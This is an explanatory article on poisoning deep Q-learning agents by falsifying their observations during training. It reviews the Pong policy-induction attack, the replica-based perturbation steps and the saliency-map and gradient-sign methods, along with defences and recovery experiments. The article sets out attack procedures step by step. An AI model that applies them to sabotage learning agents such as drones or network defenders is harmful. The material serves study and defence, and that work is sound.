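# Poisoning deep Q-learning agents by falsifying what they observe during training

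## How a deep Q-learning agent learns, and where false observations enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a road or a computer network, receives numerical rewards for what happens there, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Deep Q-learning is a widely used reinforcement learning method in which a neural network estimates how much reward each available action will bring in the long run, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Agents that choose actions this way are called value-based.

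A deep Q-learning agent generates its own training data by acting and observing what follows. Anyone who can falsify its observations during training can therefore change what it learns without touching its program. Security researchers call this a causative attack, or poisoning, because it corrupts what a system learns from, whereas other attacks only fool a system that has finished learning. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) carried out the earliest such attack on a deep Q-learning agent, which was learning to play Pong.

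### Values and updates

At each step the environment is in some state s. The agent takes an action a, the environment passes to a new state s′, and the agent receives a reward r. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with the later ones discounted:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

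The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35.

The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning rests on the Bellman equation, which Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, a survey of security problems in deep reinforcement learning, write in this form:

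Q(s, a) = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action in the state that follows. (Where chance plays a part, the right-hand side is an average over the possible next states.) The agent does not know the true values. It starts from arbitrary estimates and moves each one some way towards the right-hand side every time it gains an experience. In the simplest version the estimates sit in a table, one entry for each state and action, and a learning rate α fixes how far each entry moves:

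Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The training target is r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). Only the reward, r, comes from outside the agent. The rest is the agent's own earlier estimate for the state it believes it has reached, and a false observation first enters when the agent looks up that estimate.

### From a table to a network

A screen of pixels can take far too many forms for a table. A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network whose weights θ produce an estimate for any observation. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

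L(θ) = E[(r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ))²]

Here E is an average over past experiences, and θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2018) lists three problems the design has to overcome. Consecutive observations are too similar to serve as independent training examples, the target shifts whenever the network changes, and rewards come on very different scales. DQN handles the differences in scale by clipping rewards to between −1 and 1. Its remedies for the other two problems matter more for an attacker.

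The replay buffer stores past experiences (s, a, r, s′). The agent trains on random batches from this store instead of on its latest experience alone, a method already used in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). According to *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), mixing older and newer experiences breaks up the correlations between consecutive ones, and replay lets the agent use a rare experience in more than one update. A false experience also stays in the buffer and can keep affecting the network long after the attacker has left. But it shares each batch with unfalsified experiences, which push the network in the opposite direction.

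To keep its training targets from shifting with every update, the agent computes them with a target network, a copy of the Q-network with weights θ⁻. It holds this copy fixed for a set number of iterations, then overwrites it with the current weights. A corrupted estimate therefore reaches the training targets only when the weights are next copied, but it then affects every target that depends on it.

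The agent also needs to try actions it does not currently rate highest, or it would never find out if it had underrated them. In the ε-greedy scheme, it takes a random action with probability ε and the highest-rated one otherwise, and ε falls during training.

Double DQN, or DDQN, changes one term of the loss. The maximum over noisy estimates tends to pick out those that are too high, as van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, explain, so ordinary Q-learning sometimes arrives at unrealistically large values. DDQN lets the current network choose the next action and the target network value it:

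L(θ) = E[(r + γ Q(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ); θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ))²]

This only partly reduces the overestimation, as *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes. It also does not, in principle, protect against a false observation, since both networks receive the same s′ as input.

### What one false observation does

In state manipulation, the agent takes action a in state s and the environment moves to s′, but an attacker makes the agent observe s′ + δ while the true state remains s′. In the network-defence setting of Han and colleagues, δ makes the agent see one clean machine as compromised (a false positive) and one compromised machine as clean (a false negative). The damage can then spread by three routes.

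An attacker can change the training target by falsifying the next state the agent observes. Suppose the reward is 0, the discount is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and the agent's current estimate for the action it took is 0.8. In the true next state, the agent's estimates for the two available actions are 1.0 and 0.4. The target is 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9, and the new estimate is 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.85. If the attacker substitutes a state where those estimates are 0.3 and 0.2, the target drops to 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the new estimate is 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.27 − 0.8) = 0.535. The action and its real consequences are the same in both cases, but the false state lowers the estimate instead of raising it.

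Its behaviour may not have changed, because a value-based agent's choices depend only on how its estimates rank. If the other action available in s has a value of 0.5, the first action still ranks higher at 0.535, so the policy is unchanged. A second falsification of the same kind lowers the estimate to about 0.40, and the agent then prefers the other action. An attack can therefore distort many values without reducing the agent's reward, or do serious harm with a slight distortion where two actions are nearly tied.

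Similar arithmetic shows why the frequency of attack matters. With repeated training under a squared loss, an estimate settles near the average of its targets. If the attacker falsifies a share p of the visits, that average is 0.9 − 0.63p, which falls below the rival action's 0.5 only when p exceeds about 0.63. This figure is only illustrative, because the calculation holds the next-state values fixed, while in real training they change. Still, it gives a reason to expect performance to drop at thresholds rather than decline steadily as attacks become more frequent.

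The error also spreads to earlier states. If an earlier action leads to s with no reward, its target is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 after the correct update, but about 0.48 after the false one. Overestimation spreads the same way in ordinary Q-learning.

Prioritised replay, a refinement of the replay buffer, may increase the harm from false observations because it draws an experience more often when it differs more from the agent's current estimates. In the example, the honest experience differs from the current estimate by 0.1 and the false one by 0.53, so the agent would train on the false one more often. Han and colleagues gave their DDQN agent prioritised replay but left its effect on the attacks for later study.

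The observation that ends one experience also begins the next. When the agent acts after a falsified observation, it stores (s′ + δ, a′, r′, s″), where the reward r′ and the following state s″ come from the true state s′. The network therefore learns to associate the false observation with the consequences of the true state. For example, a defence agent that sees a compromised machine as clean, and leaves it alone, would come to associate a clean-looking network with the losses that follow. Because the network uses the same weights for all observations, this association also affects its estimates for similar observations. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, point out that if δ is small enough, the network's learned features may not distinguish the false state from the true one. What the network learns from the false state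 then applies directly to the true state.

If an attacker always disguises a given state in the same way and never makes two states look alike, the agent can in principle still learn the right action for each state, because the attack only relabels the states. An attacker who recomputes δ as the network changes removes that consistency.

The agent chooses its next action from the false state s′ + δ, but the environment responds from the true state s′. If the highest-rated action differs between the two states, the agent goes somewhere it would not have gone, and every later experience in the episode differs too. The replay buffer fills with the results of bad choices and lacks the results of good ones. Once the agent's ranking of two actions has reversed, it tries the action it now ranks lower only when it explores. With two actions and ε down to 0.02, that happens on one visit in a hundred,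 so the agent collects few of the unfalsified experiences that could correct its estimate.

Poisoning an agent differs most from poisoning a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, in the data each learns from. A classifier learns from a fixed body of data, so a defender can look for a shift in that data's statistics. An agent's data shift even without an attack as it explores, as Behzadan and Munir observe in their survey, so a shift alone is weak evidence of poisoning.

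### The position the attacker needs

To falsify a live observation, the attacker must act as a man in the middle between the environment and the agent, a position that both 2017 studies of video-game agents describe. The attacker changes the state after the environment produces it and before the agent observes it, by predicting the coming state, acting faster than the agent samples its surroundings, or delaying the observation. In a game, this means changing pixels but not the score. In the physical world, Behzadan and Munir suggest moving objects or shining a laser pointer at chosen spots. Only the laser fits the definition of state manipulation, because moved objects change the true state. The attacker has no direct control over the agent's weights, exploration or learning rule.

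These conditions are hard to meet, and the experiments assume them rather than achieve them against a deployed system. An attacker who can rewrite the replay buffer does not need this timing. But a forged record enters the buffer after the agent has already acted on the true state, so it affects behaviour only later, by changing the values the agent learns.

State manipulation is one of several ways to poison an agent. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a set of tutorial slides from MPI-SWS, gives a general attack protocol with three things that an attacker might alter as they pass between agent and environment: the state the agent perceives, the reward it perceives, and the action that reaches the environment. Changing the reward alters r in the target but not the state. Han and colleagues also tried this by flipping the signs of some rewards, which would do nothing in the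 worked update above because the reward is 0. An attacker who can set a different reward, of any size, for each state and action can make any policy look optimal by choosing Q-values that favour it and calculating the rewards that produce them. Falsifying observations gives the attacker less freedom, because the false target can only use values that the agent's own network already assigns to observations the attacker can produce.

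Environment poisoning changes the training environment itself. *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2023) addresses attacks that alter physical parameters, such as the friction of a surface. The agent observes the altered environment correctly and learns a policy that suits it, but has trouble when it must work in the unaltered one. State manipulation instead falsifies the agent's observations and leaves the environment unchanged.

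### What an attacker may know and choose

Han and colleagues use a taxonomy that researchers first developed for attacks on classifiers. It mainly distinguishes causative attacks, which interfere with training, from exploratory attacks, more commonly called test-time attacks, which feed misleading inputs to the trained system. A test-time attack does its harm while it lasts and leaves the weights unchanged.

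A white-box attacker can read the model under training. This access is hard to get in a causative attack, because the weights keep changing and the attacker needs them at each time step. A black-box attacker cannot read the model and works from a surrogate, the attacker's own substitute for the victim's model. The black-box attacker in the Pong study still knows the agent's reward function, the format of its inputs and roughly how often the agent updates its target network. The MPI-SWS slides give a theoretical example of how lacking the agent's internal values can slow an attack. In one reward-poisoning construction, where the desired policy differs from the agent's own in only a few states, the number of rounds before the agent adopts the desired policy grows polynomially with the number of states if the attacker tracks those values, and can grow exponentially if not.

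The agent and the attacker may each see the whole state of the environment (full observability) or only part of it (partial observability). *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats partial observability as the normal condition for an agent in real tasks. Such an agent can keep a running estimate of the true state and revise it with each observation, but a plain DQN uses what it observes as the state. How much either party sees is separate from its access to the model. An attacker with a perfect copy of the agent's network but only a partial view of the environment can still misjudge which falsifications would do harm, because it does not know what state the network will receive.

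Attacks also differ in aim. An indiscriminate attack is meant to lower the agent's performance in general, while a targeted one singles out a particular action or policy. In Han and colleagues' definitions, the indiscriminate attacker picks the δ that most lowers Q(s′ + δ, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent currently rates best in s′. The targeted attacker does the same for the action that a fully trained agent would take, so it must know that action. Researchers at MPI-SWS use "targeted" differently. They apply it to attacks that force one specific policy on the agent, and also to attacks that only make the agent do badly, since these target the whole set of poor policies.

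*RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) describes the attacker's budget by the number of features the attacker may change in one observation, the total number of observations it may change, and the attack probability p, which is the probability of changing any given observation. At p = 1 the attacker falsifies every observation, and at p = 0.2 it falsifies one in five on average. Timing can be limited in other ways, and Han and colleagues also let their attacker act only in the first three steps of each training episode. For images, there is usually a cap on how much each pixel's value may change, to make the change hard to notice.

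### Adversarial examples

Given a budget, the attacker still has to find a δ that works. For images the usual tool is the adversarial example, an input that differs from an ordinary one by an amount too small for a person to notice and that a neural network nevertheless gets wrong. Random noise is a poor substitute: networks misclassify adversarial examples far more often than noisy ones, even when the noise is much larger. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, is a quick way to make them. It calculates, for each pixel, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the network's error, and then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction (this ε has nothing to do with the exploration rate):

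x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J)

where J is the error and ∇ₓ J its gradient with respect to the input. Each change is tiny, but there are thousands of them and they all push the same way. Applied to a Q-network, the method treats the highest-rated action as the correct answer and looks for a picture that yields any other. It needs the network's weights. A black-box attacker gets round this because adversarial examples often transfer, so that a picture which fools one network tends to fool others trained for the same task. Where an observation is a list of zeros and ones, as in a computer network, small shifts make no sense, and the attacker can simply try out the possible flips.

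### Robustness and resilience

Behzadan and Munir's 2017 study of recovery in DQN agents distinguishes robustness, which is maintaining performance during an attack, from resilience, which is regaining performance after an attack has lowered it. The distinction matters especially in training, where an agent's performance can drop sharply and then recover as the agent continues to learn.

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness and resilience mathematically for finished policies. Both are expected sums of discounted reward. For robustness, the disturbance acts throughout the episode. For resilience, the episode starts in a state that a disturbance has already spoiled, with no further disturbance. A policy can have either quality without the other. For example, it may recover well from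 bad starting states but fail under constant sensor noise, or cope with the noise but fail to recover from a state it rarely met in training. These definitions assume a fixed policy, whereas an agent under a causative attack is still changing its policy and may improve again while the attack continues.

Behzadan and Hsu define the two words differently, for attacks at test time. Resilience is the smallest number of falsified states that does the greatest possible damage, and robustness is the greatest damage that a fixed number can do. They trained a DQN agent and two agents of other types, A2C and PPO2, to balance a pole on a cart for a maximum score of 500, then tested each against a worst-case attacker who could force the agent's lowest-rated action at will. About seven falsified states per episode lowered the DQN agent's score by 491 points. Doing the greatest possible damage to A2C,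 the most resistant of the three, took nearly nine. With only five allowed, the DQN agent lost 462.5 points and A2C lost 224. These results come from a single, simple task. Both measures describe how well a policy withstands attack, so a policy could score highly on this kind of "resilience" without ever recovering the points it lost.

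## Steering a Pong-playing agent towards a losing policy

In January 2017 Behzadan and Munir tried to control which policy an agent learned, not just spoil its training. They called their method a policy induction attack. One of their examples was a drone that learns to avoid obstacles. An attacker who controlled what it learned could deliberately make it crash, using it as a weapon. Their experiment was much smaller, with an agent learning to play Pong and an attacker who wanted it to lose.

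### The attacker's knowledge and reach

In this black-box attack, the attacker knows the reward function, the input format and the rough update rate of the target network, but not the victim's weights. Without the reward function, the attacker could estimate it by inverse reinforcement learning, which works out rewards from observed behaviour. The attacker can also guess at the victim's architecture from the type of input, because designers normally use convolutional networks for images. In their 2018 survey, Behzadan and Munir describe the same attack with a better-informed attacker, who knows the architecture and the training algorithm and has full access to the training environment. That is closer to what they tested, since the second network in their transfer experiment had a similar architecture to the first and trained on the same data.

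The attacker can alter any pixel but not the score. Behzadan and Munir limit the size of each perturbation but do not state the limit. They let the attacker alter all four consecutive frames that make up a state. If successive states share frames, as in the original DQN, the agent has already received three of the four, and an attacker who could only tamper with the screen would be too late to change them. The experiment therefore assumes access to the network's input.

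### The attack step by step

Before the victim starts training, the attacker trains its own DQN on the same game with a reward that matches the attacker's goal. In Pong, this reward is the score with its sign reversed, so the network learns to lose as many points as it can. The network's policy gives the attacker the most damaging action for any state. The attacker also creates a replica of the victim's DQN, with random starting weights, to use as a surrogate.

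Once the victim is playing, the attacker repeats this cycle at every observation, except when a game has just ended:

1. It records the state s, the victim's action a, the reward r and the next state s′, which the victim has not yet seen.
2. It looks up the action that the losing policy would take in s′.
3. It computes a perturbation δ that makes this action the highest-rated one in s′ + δ, according to the replica's target network.
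4. It trains the replica for one step on s, a, r and s′ + δ, the same experience that the victim is about to store.
5. It shows the victim s′ + δ.

The attacker copies the replica's weights into the replica's target network at fixed intervals, using its estimate of the victim's update rate to time the copies.

The idea of using a replica comes from work on classifiers. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked image classifiers on remote servers by sending them synthetic inputs and training a substitute on those inputs and the classifiers' outputs. A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84% of the adversarial examples made with the substitute. Attacking a DQN is harder in one respect, because the attacker can only watch the victim play and cannot query it. The victim also keeps changing, so the replica has to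 learn alongside it. The attack works only if the two networks, which start with different weights, become sensitive to much the same pixels.

### How the saliency map method chooses pixels

For step 3, the researchers considered two existing techniques: the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly, and the Jacobian saliency map method, which is designed to change a few pixels by a large amount. They used the saliency map method, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, in the full attack.

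Suppose the attacker wants output t of a network F to be the highest. In a classifier t is a category, and in a DQN it is an action. For each pixel xᵢ the method computes two numbers:

αᵢ = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ

βᵢ = Σ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ, summed over all outputs j other than t

αᵢ is how fast the wanted output rises as pixel i gets brighter, and βᵢ is the same rate for all the other outputs combined. The method is named after the Jacobian matrix, which is the full table of these derivatives. A pixel scores αᵢ|βᵢ| if brightening it raises the wanted output and lowers the total of the others, and zero if αᵢ is negative or βᵢ is positive. The same rule with the sign conditions reversed finds pixels to darken.

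Few single pixels pass this test, so the method searches for pairs in which one pixel can make up for a small flaw in the other. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. Each fails alone, but together they pass with α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, for a score of about 26.6. The method sets the best pair to full brightness, recomputes the derivatives and repeats until the network gives the wanted output or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit. On handwritten digits, it succeeded 97% of the time and changed about 4% of the 784 pixels, or roughly 32.

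This precision takes a lot of computation. Papernot and colleagues needed less than a second per digit, but a later survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), calls the method very slow. A digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, while a Pong state in Behzadan and Munir's set-up, with four frames of 80 by 80 pixels, has about 328 million. The game delivered eight frames a second. Behzadan and Munir adapted it to tolerate delays caused by the victim's training, and they do not report how long the perturbations took to compute, so it is unknown whether the attack could keep up with a game without this tolerance for delays.

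The changes may not be subtle either. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked trained Pong agents with a variant of the gradient-sign method that also changes a few pixels by a large amount. In one case the best perturbation they found was a fake ball below the real one, and a person watching the screen could see it.

### The three experiments

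The victim was a DQN with the standard Atari design that could move up, move down or stand still. Its opponent followed simple rules and had modest skill. Without an attack, the agent needed about 1.5 million iterations, or 16 hours on a rented server, to win 51% of the time. After two weeks of training, it won more than 80% of the time.

In the first experiment, Behzadan and Munir saved copies of the victim's target network at regular intervals during ordinary training. They drew 100 observations from the victim's replay buffer and, with full access to the network, tried to alter each one so that the network would choose a randomly selected action other than the best. The saliency map method succeeded on all 100 at every stage of training. The gradient-sign method, with a fixed limit on the size of the change, had a success rate that fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 further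 observations the victim trained on, possibly because training widens the gaps between the values of good and bad actions, so a change of the same size alters the chosen action less often. The two methods are hard to compare, though, because the paper reports no limit on how many pixels the saliency method could change, and a method that can keep changing pixels until it succeeds should rarely fail.

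The second experiment tested whether the perturbations would also work on a network that the attacker had not used to make them. The researchers trained another Q-network on the same replay buffer and showed it the perturbed observations from the first experiment. More than 70% of them, from both methods, also affected it. This was early evidence that adversarial examples transfer between DQNs. But the policy induction attack depends on the victim taking a particular wrong action, and Behzadan and Munir do not state how often the second network chose the same wrong action as the first. With three actions, a perturbation that only stopped the network from choosing its best action would still produce the intended one about half the time by chance.

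The similar architectures and identical data also favoured transfer. Huang and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred less well between trained agents when the attacker knew less about the victim. Examples made on another agent trained with the same algorithm did less harm than those made on the victim itself. Examples made on an agent trained with a different algorithm generally did even less harm, though in most games they still lowered the score considerably. Han and colleagues later studied transfer between DDQN and actor-critic agents in network defence.

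In the third experiment, the full attack, the victim trained on the true score while the attacker perturbed every observation with the saliency map method, using a replica trained on the victim's observations. Behzadan and Munir compared the victim's reward, measured as the current score minus the average score, with that of an agent training undisturbed. The victim's reward soon fell below the other agent's, and the victim kept losing until the experiment ended.

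The result rests on one curve for each agent, with no repeated runs, even though the researchers note that similar Q-networks trained on the same observations end up with different weights. Huang and colleagues, in contrast, trained five agents from different starting weights for each game and algorithm. The Pong attack also altered every observation, and by the end of the same year Behzadan and Munir called this unlikely in practice.

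In *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) found some support in other games. They repeated the black-box attack on Enduro, Assault and a third Atari game that they call "Blackout", presumably Breakout, and the performance of ordinary DQN agents declined in all three. This time the attacker used the gradient-sign method, changed no pixel by more than 1/255 of its range, and waited until the agent had nearly finished learning. So a much smaller change can disrupt training, and in more than one game. These runs did not test whether an attacker can steer an agent from the start.

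### A chosen policy, or only bad play?

Losing was a poor goal for testing whether an attacker can choose the policy an agent learns. An agent that has learned nothing also loses at Pong, as does a competent agent whose view of the ball is wrong. The falling curve could therefore mean that the victim learned the losing policy, failed to learn a good one, or learned something useful but could not apply it to false frames.

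Later descriptions of the attack differ on whether it stops the agent from learning or steers it towards a losing policy. In February 2017 Huang and colleagues described its intent as preventing the agent "from learning anything meaningful". A year later, in their own survey, Behzadan and Munir claimed that the attacker could drive the agent to an always-losing policy in almost as many training steps as it takes to reach the best performance, but the curve in the original paper is not enough to establish this.

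The update rule also gives a reason to doubt that the victim adopts the attacker's policy. Behzadan and Munir argue that if the false states make the training loss smallest for a particular action, learning will favour that action. But the training target is r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′ + δ, a′), which depends on the value of the highest-rated action and not on which action it is. Making the losing action the highest-rated one in the false state therefore does not reinforce it. The victim does take that action on its next move, but the game still returns the true score. If the move loses a point, the victim receives −1 and lowers its estimate for that action in that false state, so the attacker has to keep finding new perturbations to induce the same action. This may be enough to keep the agent losing for as long as the attack lasts, but that is different from training it to follow a losing policy.

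The simplest way to distinguish between the explanations would have been to stop the attack, show the agent clean frames and count how often its actions matched the losing policy. The January 2017 paper has no such test. Behzadan and Munir did test agents on clean frames in a December 2017 study. Agents in that study recovered if the attacker perturbed only a minority of observations, but those attacked at every step played badly on clean frames. The attack had therefore damaged their learning, but the attacker aimed only to cause any wrong action, so the study does not show that an agent can learn a policy the attacker has chosen.

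Random noise would be another useful control, to test whether the careful choice of pixels matters. According to Behzadan and Munir's survey, Kos and Song made this comparison on an actor-critic Pong agent, which learns a policy directly alongside its value estimates. Adversarial perturbations disrupted its training far more than random ones did.

A goal other than losing would be the clearest test of steering. In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) tried to make Pong agents hit the middle fifth of the opponent's line, whether or not this won the point. As a baseline for their own method, they adapted the policy induction attack, in which a DQN trained for the new goal chose an action and the gradient-sign method made the perturbation meant to make the agent take it. On five agents they had trained themselves, the baseline forced the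 chosen action between 86% and 95% of the time, and these agents hit the middle about as often as agents trained for that goal from scratch. On three agents that OpenAI had trained for longer, it forced the chosen action only 49% to 61% of the time, and the attack worked much less well.

False observations can therefore steer an agent's play towards a goal other than simple failure. But Tretschk and colleagues attacked agents that had already been trained, using full access to their weights. The attack never changed those weights, so the agents would have returned to ordinary play as soon as it stopped. The 2017 claim is about steering an agent as it learns. The experiments covered here support steering in trained agents and disruption in agents that are still learning, but in none of them did an attacker steer an agent as it learned.

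### Doubts about defences

Behzadan and Munir tested no defence, but they gave reasons to distrust the two leading ones, both from work on classifiers. Adversarial training adds perturbed examples to the training data. They thought this only raises the amount of perturbation an attacker needs, and that finding every possible adversarial example would take too much computation. A retrained network also has new adversarial examples of its own. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, to make the second less sensitive to small changes. Other researchers had recently broken this defence.

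Such defences are even weaker when the attacker has a replica of the victim. Papernot and colleagues found that their black-box attack got past earlier defences because these protected only the victim, and the attacker computed its perturbations on an undefended substitute. These are good reasons for caution, but they concern classifiers that have already been trained. A DQN that trains under attack is in effect doing adversarial training, and the recoveries reported in December 2017 suggest that this can help it more than the January paper allowed for.

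Behzadan and Munir themselves proposed two defences, based on the course of training. The first was to detect regular patterns in the perturbations and remove them before the agent learns from them. The second, adaptive exploration, would let the rate of random actions rise as well as fall, depending on how well the agent is doing. An ordinary DQN takes fewer random actions as training goes on, so the attacker's control over its behaviour grows. With three actions, an agent acting entirely at random would take the attacker's preferred action only a third of the time.

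They did not test the idea. Its weakness is that random actions cost the agent points without correcting the false observations. An attacker could keep the agent exploring indefinitely by keeping its score low, and the agent would then never learn to play.

Later work changed how agents explore without taking up this proposal. In their 2018 experiments on three Atari games, Behzadan and Munir replaced random actions with random noise in the network's weights, and training adjusted the amount of noise. These agents withstood the black-box attack much better than ordinary ones, and the attack barely affected them in Assault. The researchers attribute this to noisy weights making perturbations from a replica less likely to transfer. That would not help against an attacker who can read the weights. In their white-box attacks of December 2017, agents with noisy weights had lost more of their score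 than agents using ordinary random actions.

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, instead changed which actions the agent tries. Their agent, which learned to balance a pole on a cart, more often explored the actions that would harm it most if an attacker forced it to take them. The resulting policy was harder to attack than one trained with ordinary exploration, but the exploration rate still fell on a fixed schedule, regardless of how well the agent was doing.

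## Recovery from intermittent attacks in Breakout and Pong

The attacker in the January 2017 Pong experiment falsified every observation, but an attacker who has to intercept each frame in time would probably miss some. In December 2017, Behzadan and Munir therefore tested DQN agents against an attacker who falsified only a share of their observations. When that share was 20% or 40%, the agents' scores fell at first but recovered while the attack continued. The scores did not recover when the share was 80% or more.

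Later papers cite the study as evidence that a DQN agent can adapt to an attack on its training. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) also cites it this way, but adds that such defences do not guarantee better performance under attack. Other experiments support this caution. Their results mostly agree that near-constant attack ruins a DQN agent's training, but cast doubt on how much protection a recovered agent has gained.

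### An attacker who misses some frames

The attacker sits between the game and the agent and perturbs each observation with probability p. To study the worst case, Behzadan and Munir gave the attacker white-box access at every step. The attacker does not need to know the reward function, the rules of the game or how the agent explores.

The attacker uses the fast gradient sign method and changes each pixel by at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, about one brightness level in an ordinary digital image. The attacker tries only to make the agent take a different action from the one the agent would have chosen, not to impose a particular policy.

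Some attempts to mislead the agent will fail. In the January study, the gradient-sign method with a fixed limit failed more often the longer the victim had trained. The December agents were close to fully trained, so the share of observations that misled them was probably lower than p. Behzadan and Munir do not report that share.

The agents had the standard Atari design and played Breakout or Pong. Some explored with the ε-greedy scheme and others with NoisyNet, which uses random noise in the network's weights. The attack started once an agent's average score was at or near its best, with p set to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 or 1.0.

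### Which agents recovered

At p = 0.2 and p = 0.4, the score fell steadily to a minimum and then rose back towards its best level. Behzadan and Munir call this turning point a phase transition. At p = 0.8 and p = 1.0, the agents had not recovered by the end of the experiment. The pattern was the same in both games and with both exploration methods.

These scores are averages over the latest 100 episodes, so even an instant drop in performance would appear as a gradual decline over 100 episodes. Some instant drop is likely, because a perturbed observation can make the agent choose a wrong action before the agent learns from it. Part of the steady decline may therefore come from the averaging rather than from gradual damage to what the agent had learned.

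Behzadan and Munir then tested the resulting policies on clean frames. Agents that had adapted to attacks at p = 0.2 or 0.4 played almost as well as an agent trained without any attack. Agents trained at p = 0.8 or 1.0 played far worse.

In another test, the attacker perturbed every observation, within the same limit of 0.004. The agents that had trained under attack did better than the one that had not, but they still lost at Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) report in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that training under attack raised the score on attacked Pong from −21 to −5.

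Behzadan and Munir do not state how many agents they trained for each setting. The broad pattern is unlikely to have arisen by chance, because it appeared in both games and with both ways of exploring. Finer comparisons, such as which agent began to recover sooner, are less reliable.

### Recovery while the attack goes on

The attack never stopped in these experiments. Agents that "recovered" learned to play well while the attacker kept perturbing a fifth or two-fifths of their observations, so they adapted to a steady attack. The experiments don't show what happens after an attack ends. An agent that collapsed at p = 0.8 might regain its skill on clean observations, or it might need retraining from scratch.

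The experiment also leaves a wide gap between the highest p at which agents recovered and the lowest at which they failed to, so the threshold could be 0.45 or 0.75. Agents that didn't recover in the time allowed might have done so in a longer run.

The late start probably helped the agents. An agent near its best has a network that already picks out the ball and the paddle, and a replay buffer full of clean experience from good play. An agent attacked from its first step would have neither, but it would act mostly at random at first, so the false observations would have less influence on its actions. Behzadan and Munir did not test this case.

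### What the replay buffer can explain

Behzadan and Munir attribute the turning point to the replay buffer. The agent can learn to cope with perturbed observations only once the buffer holds enough of them for its random batches to represent them properly. They call this amount a critical mass.

The buffer changes slowly. If it holds one million experiences and an attack at p = 0.4 has lasted 100,000 steps, new experiences have replaced a tenth of its contents. The attacker perturbed the observation in 40% of the new ones, so perturbed observations make up 4% of the buffer, and a batch of 32 experiences contains about one on average. Meanwhile, the agent has acted on perturbed observations at 40% of its steps since the attack began. The share in the buffer reaches 40% only after a million steps, when no experience from before the attack is left.

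This could explain a delay before recovery, but its length depends on the buffer size, which Behzadan and Munir do not give. Tretschk and colleagues used a buffer of 100,000 for their Atari agents. In a buffer that small, the same 100,000 attacked steps would replace the entire contents, and the perturbed share would be 40% instead of 4%.

This explanation does not account for the failures at higher p. In a buffer of one million, perturbed observations reach 4% of the contents after 200,000 steps at p = 0.2, but after only 50,000 at p = 0.8 and 40,000 at p = 1.0. If an agent needed only a critical mass of perturbed experience to recover, the most heavily attacked agents would have recovered first.

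Those failures more likely result from a shortage of clean experience. Each stored experience contains two observations, the state before the action and the state after it. If the attacker picks observations independently, both are clean with probability (1 − p)². Once the buffer's contents have been fully replaced, 64% of experiences are clean at p = 0.2, 36% at 0.4, 4% at 0.8 and none at 1.0. At 0.8 the agent therefore has very little clean experience to learn how the game really responds.

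Behzadan and Hsu's 2019 study of the pole-balancing task provides some evidence for this. They attacked a trained DQN agent at the same four values of p, and again the agent recovered quickly at 0.2 and 0.4 but did not recover within the run at 0.8 or 1.0. At the two higher values, the score peaked early and then collapsed. The peaks faded about 50,000 steps into the attack, and the buffer held exactly 50,000 experiences. Behzadan and Hsu conclude that clean experience from before the attack had supported the agent's performance until new experience overwrote it. The timing fits this explanation well, though the evidence comes from a single simple task.

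### A threshold of one half?

Behzadan and Hsu also tried to derive the threshold. Take all the stored experiences that begin in a state s, and let q be the share that comes from the attack. In slightly simplified notation, the agent's expected error at s is

E[error(s)] = q · T_false + (1 − q) · T_clean − V(s)

where V(s) is the current estimate of the state's worth, T_clean is the training target from an ordinary experience, and T_false is the target from an experience that the attacker has falsified. The false targets pull the estimate away from its proper value. For this bias to shrink, Behzadan and Hsu require the chance of drawing a clean experience to keep rising as training goes on. They then state that, for an attacker who always succeeds and is content with any wrong action, and for an agent that samples its buffer uniformly, the requirement reduces to p < 0.5.

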